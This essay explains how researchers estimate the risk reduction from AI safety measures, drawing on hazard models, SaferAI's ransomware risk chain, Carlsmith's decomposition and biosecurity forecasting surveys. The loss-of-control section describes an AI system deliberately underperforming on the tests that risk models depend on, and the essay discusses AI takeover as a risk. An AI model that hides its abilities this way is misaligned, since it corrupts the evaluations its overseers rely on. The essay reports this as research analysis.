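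The group's staff have since cast doubt on the regime. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that in practice companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their own proposal, which limits the computing power spent on capability research, would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Gan's year of delay, which brings the risk down to 40 percent, is hard to reconcile with their view, though the two delays come about in different ways.

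In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same hazard equation to ask whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety. Under the main policy, customers give it up and lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, while every new capability still arrives on its original date. The extra safety research comes early so that it protects more of what follows. Catastrophe probability falls to 51 percent from a baseline of 75 percent, or to 14 percent from a baseline of 25 percent.

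Those are reductions of 24 and 11 points, but in both cases the policy removes a little under half of the cumulative hazard. Someone who rejected the 75 percent figure could still accept that result if they accepted the productivity of safety research. For the lower case, Gan also scales down the AI Futures Project's second judgment, from 40 to 10 percent, which keeps the fitted productivity essentially unchanged. The agreement between the two cases is therefore not independent evidence that safety research works this well.

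The productivity of safety research can reverse the direction of an effect. Taking computing power from capability research slows development, and at the fitted productivity this removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the same amount from customers. Gan finds that below about 16 percent of the fitted productivity, the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning, so customers become the better source. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

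Gan also assumes that customers get 45 percent of computing power, whereas Anthropic's 2026 accounts imply that at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on computing went to paying customers.

In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), lengthening development reduces risk far more than a bigger safety budget does. The paper compares three labs racing each other with the same labs under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. Under the common rule, development takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent. If the labs keep racing but each raises its safety share to 25 percent, the risk falls only to 53.6 percent.

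However, that result assumes that safety research keeps removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month for almost six years. The model assumes diminishing returns to computing power but not to time. If researchers made the easy discoveries in the first two years and then slowed down, the 4.1 percent would be far too low. In the staffing model, by contrast, each doubling of the field adds the same number of points, so each further point takes more people than the last.

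### Buying risk reduction with money

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from money instead of researchers or months. Part of the risk in this model is impossible to remove, and spending wears down the rest exponentially:

remaining risk = unremovable part + removable part × e^(−effectiveness × spending)

In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, as a single event ten years from now. Half of that risk is removable, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, about 1.6 years' worth in total. This eliminates two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction to 0.67 percent, a reduction of a third of a percentage point, or about 3,300 microdooms.

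Such a small reduction can justify so much spending because US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones counts only people now alive. Giving some weight to a future population the size of today's raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

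Jones doesn't know how effective the spending would be, just as Gan doesn't know how productive safety research is, so Jones tries a wide range of values. In ten million simulations, the initial risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, the removable share between 0 and 100 percent, and the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent. The average best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the simulations it was at least 1 percent. But in a third of the simulations the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, making the spending one-fifth as effective is enough to reduce the best level to zero.

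The part of the risk that spending cannot remove also caps what safety work can achieve, and Gan's equation has no such cap. If that part is half of the risk, safety work can halve the risk at most once, whereas reaching Gan's limit takes 5.8 halvings. Neither economist has evidence on whether such a part exists. It would exist if, for instance, some of the danger came from developers who ignore safety research altogether.

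### Turning days of delay into probability

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or perhaps slightly more. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects this wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

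These estimates are in days and weeks because they come from a model of how fast AI progresses. Converting them into a change in catastrophe probability also requires knowing how much hazard lies ahead, how much of it a day of safety research removes, how dangerous it is to spend that day with existing models, and whether rival companies wait too.

Gan's scenario provides values for the first three. At the start of takeoff, a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 and adds about 0.002 of exposure, a net reduction of 0.117. A pause of two to three days would give a net reduction of roughly 0.01. From a baseline of 75 percent, that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, or 2,000 to 3,000 microdooms over the takeoff period. From a baseline of 10 percent with the same productivity, the reduction is 500 to 800 microdooms. Both estimates assume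 that all frontier development pauses while safety research continues as usual. The reduction is smaller if rivals continue, and the pause only adds exposure if safety research achieves nothing.

The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. In Gan's basic scenario, a month of delay lowers the risk most at the start, but after month 15.9 it raises the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view and cares most about slowing down late in the process, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance.

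Gan tests that argument by assuming that stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. With this change alone, the best time for a year-long pause is still the very beginning, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value as models improve, the best starting date moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then, instead of pausing at once, lowers the remaining probability of catastrophe from 30 to 27 percent.

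## Building a risk estimate from measurable steps

Gan and Jones both start with someone's existing judgment of the total risk, then work out how much of it safety work removes. An analyst can instead use a risk model to calculate the total from the steps that lead to a catastrophe. A safeguard's effect is then the amount the total falls when the safeguard changes one of those steps.

SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, published a method of this kind in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. These models measure harm as money lost in a year, which is very different from human extinction, but cyberattacks are common enough to provide some real data.

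### One ransomware model from start to finish

The method starts by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI used published lists that give 560 possible combinations. The team kept nine, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit. It favoured realistic attacks that have happened often and that AI is likely to help with.

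In one of the nine scenarios, about ten skilled criminals with around $1 million in resources attack a company of 75 to 250 employees. They get in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-connected system, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. This is the only scenario for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

The next step is to split the scenario into factors:

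expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The team splits the chance of success further into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve inside a network. It includes a stage only if failing there would make the whole attack fail. It stops splitting when the details would be guesswork, since nobody outside a state's cyber unit knows exactly which methods that unit would use.

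Third, the team estimates each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.

| Factor | Most likely value without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this attack | 10 (90 percent range 1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (90 percent range 75 to 500) |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
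| Encrypting files and disrupting the business | 80% |
| Victim pays, once the attack has worked | about 30% |

The figure of ten groups starts from an estimated 700 that rent ransomware from its makers. About 200 are the right size, 40 percent of those attack companies this large, 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. Some of these shares are uncertain. Estimates of how often ransomware attacks include data theft range from 30 to 96 percent, and the team chose 40 percent because that source's figure was the easiest to use.

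The estimated number of attempts is also a compromise. A group would have enough working hours for about 150 attempts a year, known successes imply about 350, and earning a steady income would require about 400.

The success rates of the five technical stages in the table multiply to 10.9 percent. The stages left out of the table almost always succeed, and the study uses an overall success rate of about 10 percent. On the central values, ten groups together make 2,000 attempts a year, about 218 succeed and about 66 victims pay. At the $100,000 ransom these groups typically seek, payments total $6.6 million a year. This excludes the cost of recovery, which victims bear whether or not they pay.

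### From a benchmark score to a change in harm

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the factors. These could include incident reports or trials that compare people working with and without AI, but SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them on a new model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists many candidates, including a test with over 2,000 multiple-choice questions.

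That 2026 catalogue is meant to help evaluators spot dangerous levels of ability before harm escalates. For a risk model, Murray and colleagues also needed tasks that resemble real attacks and can be ranked by difficulty, which ruled out multiple-choice questions. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is built on real software flaws that people were rewarded for finding.

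Fifth, experts translate the indicators into factors. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated, for example, how likely a particular criminal group is to get into the network with an AI system's help if a given task is the hardest that the system can solve. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They did this for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), and then answered again.

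Experts at the workshop disagreed in ways that a single total would have hidden. Some doubted that AI would create many new ransomware groups, because the main barrier to entry is being accepted by other criminals. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also disagreed about whether an AI system good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

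AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so converting a score into a "hardest task" is somewhat artificial. The best agent on BountyBench at the time solved five tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47. These ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The human experts had rated only five of the tasks, and the team used the one it describes as 13th. Its own table ranks that task 16th, above the cutoff of 14, so by its own rule the team should have used the task ranked 3rd, which would have lowered the estimate. On the other hand, the BountyBench leaderboard left out newer and stronger models.

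The last step is to combine the estimates. Multiplying the most likely values gives too low a total, because the ranges are lopsided: there could be 30 more criminal groups than the central estimate, but at most ten fewer. For such quantities the study takes the average to be

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Even if 1 and 40 were the outer limits, this would give 13.5 groups. The same formula gives 229 attempts per group, so the expected number of attempts is about 3,100 a year instead of 2,000.

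The team uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry the whole range through to the total. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Total attempts could range from 75, if one group makes 75, to 20,000, if 40 groups make 500 each. That is a 267-fold difference, but the number of groups and the attempts per group rarely reach the same extreme together. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the middle 90 percent of results spans a factor of roughly 60.

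The factors are linked in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities each probability depends on. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, so an analyst can enter a new model's scores and get a new distribution of harm.

The human experts expected AI to increase the harm from this attack, both with the best systems of autumn 2025 and with a system that solves every task. Their average increase was above the middle half of the simulated results because a small share of very bad outcomes raised it. Uncertainty also grew with AI ability.

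Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their values for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so three values that are each 70 percent too low make the total 97 percent too low. The human estimate of the increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one, so the totals for the other eight scenarios may well be too low.

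### Putting a safeguard into the chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model raises the chance of getting into the network from 60 to 75 percent and the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 70 percent. An attempt then succeeds 19.1 percent of the time, up from 10.9 percent, and yearly ransoms rise from $6.6 million to $11.5 million. The developer then adds a safeguard that denies the model's help to half of all attempts. The success rate for those attempts returns to 10.9 percent, the average across all attempts falls to 15 percent, and yearly ransoms fall to $9 million. The safeguard prevents about $2.5 million in ransoms a year, 21 percent of the total and half of what the AI model added.

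Murray and colleagues propose a similar calculation, with a multiplier for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model. They left the multiplier out because attackers could still get round the safeguards of even the leading models. It should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Applying it to the whole $11.5 million would credit the developer with preventing attacks that criminals would have carried out without AI. The developer deserves even less credit if blocked attackers switch to a model whose safeguards they can remove.

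Victims' own defences can do more, because they also work against attackers who don't use AI. Offline backups that cut the chance of serious disruption from 80 to 40 percent would halve the number of successful attacks expected per year, which is the hazard rate. At least one ransomware attack is practically certain to succeed each year, so only the amount of harm is informative. If experts expect a catastrophic attack 0.01 times a year, halving the probability of success at one step would lower the yearly probability of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

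The relative reduction in harm varies much less than the total harm. If the analyst uses the same random draws with and without the safeguard, the number of attackers cancels out of the comparison. The backups then halve the harm whether there is one criminal group or 40. The number does not cancel out if the safeguard changes how many groups attack.

The chain also shows where a safeguard reduces expected harm most. Lowering a step's success rate by ten percentage points cuts expected harm by an eighth if the step succeeds 80 percent of the time, and by a fifth if it succeeds half the time.

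### Scenarios nobody wrote down

The nine models together don't cover all cyber risk. SaferAI had to narrow each scenario to make it specific enough to estimate, and it chose mostly kinds of attack that have happened before. Murray and colleagues accept that this leaves out new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm that is itself an AI system, but they consider the omission tolerable for forecasts of about a year. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in a way the model doesn't include. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity.

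For catastrophes with no precedent, the missing scenarios could be most of the risk. *Dark Speculation*, a proposal from November 2025, tries to supply them by combining storytelling with insurance methods. One group writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive the combined distribution of losses.

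The underwriters' estimates can be combined as hazard rates. Suppose they expect three separate catastrophes once every 200, 500 and 1,000 years. The rates add up to 0.008 a year, or a 7.7 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade. If the writers then think of a fourth, which the underwriters expect once every 250 years, the chance rises to 11.3 percent. An organisation that tracked its safety progress this way would have to recalculate its old estimates with the new scenario included, or safety would appear to have worsened only because the writers had thought of another scenario.

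Each added detail makes a story less probable, but people often find a vivid account more believable than a bare one. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart therefore helps only if vivid detail doesn't sway the underwriters.

### Errors inside the chain

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 80 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 40 percent of the time. The average across all attackers is 60 percent per step, which multiplies to 7.8 percent over five steps. The true success rate is 16.9 percent, because the attackers who get through the early steps are mostly the skilled ones. SaferAI asks its experts to assume success at the previous step, but an expert who forgot to adjust for this would cut the estimate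 in this example by about half.

The questions don't cover links between the larger factors. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. The nine models hold defences constant and treat the number of attackers as unrelated to their success rate. SaferAI's researchers say they could model such links, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out.

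The method also handles rare, enormous losses poorly, and these are the whole subject of a catastrophe model. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, not how bad the worst attack could be. Murray and colleagues say this probably makes the total too low when a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

The treatment of uncertainty can distort a risk estimate. In two of the nine models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, help from 2025 AI systems appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But those experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those used for the world without AI. Trimming a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so some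 of the apparent reduction in risk came from the shape of the ranges.

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 percent of the tasks it attempted in autumn 2025. Once AI systems solve every task, the risk model gives them all the same risk estimate, even if later ones are more capable. SaferAI therefore chose benchmarks that AI systems had not yet fully solved, but it would have to find new ones, and pay experts to rate them, whenever systems solved the old ones. It is working on adding richer evidence, such as tests on simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

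Some experts made clear mistakes. One gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. To test its reviewers, SaferAI falsified three of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and used figures for a world without AI, which can be compared with past records, unlike estimates of the effect of an AI system more capable than any yet built.

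### From ransomware to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, because each has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Loss of control fits less well because there is no history of attacks without AI to start from, and the actor is the same system whose test scores are used in the risk model. If the system deliberately underperforms in tests, every factor based on them will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such hidden ability would outweigh every other number in the risk model. SaferAI has since said that it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

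Researchers had already tried to break down existential risk as a whole. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
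| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5 percent. Raising each probability by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 100 percent) gives 12.7 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 percent. That eightfold range is large for an estimate that people hope will show the effect of a single safety measure.

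*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) turned this kind of reasoning into a model in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. It started from Carlsmith's report and let users enter their own probabilities and see how much each disagreement affected the result, which helps show why two people disagree. But the inputs are judgments about events that have never happened, whereas the ransomware model can at least start from counts of criminal groups and victims.

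Splitting a catastrophe into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Someone unwilling to assign any step more than 80 percent will give a six-step catastrophe at most about a 26 percent chance, even if each step is close to certain. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The chain may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Listing many separate routes has the opposite effect, since a small probability for each can add up to a large total.

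Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. They want research on AI systems that developers can prove are safe, so that protection against the worst outcomes doesn't depend only on estimates.

### Asking about the steps or about the total

Critics of SaferAI's approach think it would be more accurate to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly how much harm it will do. Those experts could allow for companies improving their defences, governments stepping in, or defenders using the same AI to find their own flaws first. SaferAI's step-by-step model leaves these out, and any of them could change the total more than all ten factors together. The critics also doubt that anyone can learn much about a model as capable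 as Claude Mythos Preview from two benchmark scores.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts asked to estimate the total risk may each imagine a different attack, and no one will know why their answers disagree. The researchers also point to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts, though they concede that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. A company also can't work out which safeguard to improve from the total alone.

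They also report that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but this is weaker support than it seems. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together, and SaferAI chose that structure for them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related risk. Experts who rate very small steps may each picture a different way of carrying them out, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

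SaferAI also defends the attempt by citing the first full risk model of nuclear reactors, which the NRC published in 1975. The model drew heavy criticism, and the NRC withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the model had shown that small, ordinary failures contributed more to the danger than the dramatic ones regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with such failures. Reactor modellers, however, had the kind of failure records that AI lacks.

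The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the chain, but they have so far lacked the money and the experts' time. Until someone does this, the models are better suited to comparing safeguards than to estimating the level of risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

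## Asking experts for the risk with and without safeguards

Experts can estimate the total probability of a catastrophe twice, once without a set of safeguards and once with them, instead of estimating each step towards it. The difference is their estimate of the absolute reduction in probability. This method, called paired elicitation, depends on the same people answering both questions.

Suppose one expert estimates the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent without safeguards and 2 percent with them, and another estimates 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. Both think the safeguards halve the risk, though they disagree about its size. If a researcher had asked the first expert only about the risk with safeguards and the second only about the risk without them, the answers would have been 2 percent and 0.1 percent, and the safeguards would seem to make catastrophe 20 times more likely.

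### Epidemics with and without safeguards

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the generalists had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants gave one estimate with no assumptions about AI and further estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability.

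| What the experts assumed | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can remove its protections.) Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and screen orders for anything suspicious.

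With the safeguards, the median estimate of the annual risk falls from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, an absolute reduction of 0.85 percentage points and a relative reduction of 68 percent, or about 1.65 halvings. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation.

The 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent answers assume different AI abilities, so part of the 1.1-point gap between them has nothing to do with safeguards. Readers could easily mistake the whole gap for the reduction from safeguards, because the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives one figure and then the other.

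The Forecasting Research Institute says the safeguards come close to cancelling the risk that AI adds, because 0.4 percent is near the original 0.3 percent. A fair comparison needs a fourth number, the risk with the safeguards but without the new AI ability. This number should be below 0.3 percent, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who don't use AI. If it were 0.2 percent, AI would still double the risk in a world with every safeguard in place.

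Subtracting medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts' estimates fall from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, from 1.25 to 1.2 percent and from 10 to 0.3 percent. Their median estimate falls from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, as in the study, which is a drop of 0.85 percentage points, but the median of their individual reductions is only 0.1 points. Calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median is safer.

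A step-by-step model of a narrower danger gives broadly similar results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the annual probability that attackers working alone or in groups of up to five would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The central estimate was 0.15 percent, rising to 1 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helped attackers plan. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

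AI therefore multiplies the risk by six or seven in Righetti's model and by four or five in the survey. The absolute risks are much less certain than these multiples. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI abilities and from 0.15 to 13 percent with them, so the top of the range without them is above the central estimate with them. The two sources are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a forecasting survey for Righetti.

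### How the forecasts held up

TIME reported that the experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. By April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio, working with the institute, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. AI could probably also give good long answers to questions about creating biological threats, which was another of the 13 abilities.

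This affects the 0.3 percent as well as the timing. A forecaster's overall estimate is an average of the risk if AI reaches the ability and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who says 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the ability can give the ability at most a one in five chance, since a fifth of 1.5 percent is 0.3 percent. Once AI had the ability, that person's estimate should have risen towards 1.5 percent.

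A later survey found no sign of such a rise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts some months after o3 had passed the virology threshold. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The panel was different, and respondents may have taken into account safeguards that companies had added in the meantime. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people revise their estimates as much as their conditional forecasts imply.

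The answers also varied widely. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. A relative reduction of 68 percent would lower a 1 percent risk by 0.68 percentage points and a 0.005 percent risk by 0.0034 percentage points.

The forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment that tested AI's practical help more directly. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the AI group did, a difference small enough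 to be chance.

Forecasters in one survey underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, while those in the other overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

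More encouragingly, the two panels gave almost the same answer under similar assumptions. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that half of novices succeeded at the laboratory tasks, the median estimate was 1.3 percent. The earlier panel had given 1.25 percent for a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, though the tasks in the two surveys aren't the same.

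That assumption was far from what the experiment found, however, and forecasters who had seen the results expected only 11 percent of an AI-assisted group to succeed in 2030. Safeguards would reduce the risk by 0.85 points if AI made half of non-experts capable of building a dangerous virus. Someone who gives that scenario a 10 percent chance should count only 0.085 points for it when estimating the safeguards' value today, then add whatever they achieve in less extreme cases.

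### Twenty-four risks and two futures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This is meant to let them learn from each other without deferring to those with the highest status.

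The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The points they put on the catastrophic level are their catastrophe probability.

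They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The experts didn't say how likely each future was, so neither is a forecast of what will happen.

Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting expensive cyberattacks and few deaths.

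Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10 percent for five of them, and no risk fell below 5 percent. The table gives the averages for five of the 24 risks, with reductions calculated from the published figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Halvings of hazard |
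|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 points | 44% | 0.9 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% | 0.9 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% | 0.8 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% | 1.0 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 points | 58% | 1.3 |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 percent were environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. Centralisation of power has the smallest relative reduction in the table. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

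The largest absolute reductions were for risks with a high initial probability. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a higher starting probability may leave more room to fall. The relative reductions range from 39 to 58 percent, which is weak evidence that room to fall isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, they should all be about the same.

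Experts in this Delphi study estimated a 21 percent chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, whereas the biorisk panel's 0.3 percent a year comes to about 1.5 percent over the same period. The Delphi category covers far more than epidemics and counts financial losses, so the gap doesn't show that one panel was wrong. But a nine-point reduction in one study can't be compared with a 0.85-point reduction in the other.

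### Why the 24 probabilities don't add up

Under business as usual, 18 of the probabilities are 10 percent or more and the other six are above 5 percent, so they add up to at least 210 percent. This total is the expected number of categories in which a catastrophe occurs, roughly two or more, and not the probability of a catastrophe.

The categories overlap, so one disaster can count several times. If someone carries out an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped them build, the attack belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It may also belong under competitive dynamics, which covers companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. Even separate catastrophes may share a cause, such as weak regulation, which makes them more likely to happen together.

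The chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore be almost anything above the largest single figure. If every catastrophe in the other categories also counted as one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5 percent. If the 24 risks were independent, it would be at least 89 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this joint probability, and they warn readers not to conclude that the experts think it is high.

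The reductions can't be added either, because preventing a single biological attack could be counted in two or three rows. Those in the table total more than 40 percentage points, about twice the largest starting probability. To find the overall reduction, a researcher would have to ask the same experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe with and without safeguards.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

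Asking experts for the risk with and without safeguards may not measure the safeguards' effect, even if the experts answer both questions perfectly. A conditional forecast is the probability of catastrophe given that, say, governments pass a DNA screening law. A causal estimate is how much that probability would change if someone brought the law about and left everything else as it was. The difference between the forecasts with and without the law can differ from the causal estimate, because a world that passes such a law may already be safer, or more dangerous, than one that doesn't.

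Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to be careful, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, or careless, in which case it is 3 percent. A safety law would not change the risk in either case, but careful governments would pass it 80 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent of the time. Four fifths of the futures with the law would then have careful governments, so the average risk with the law is 1.4 percent. Without the law, it is 2.6 percent. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other makes the useless law appear to reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

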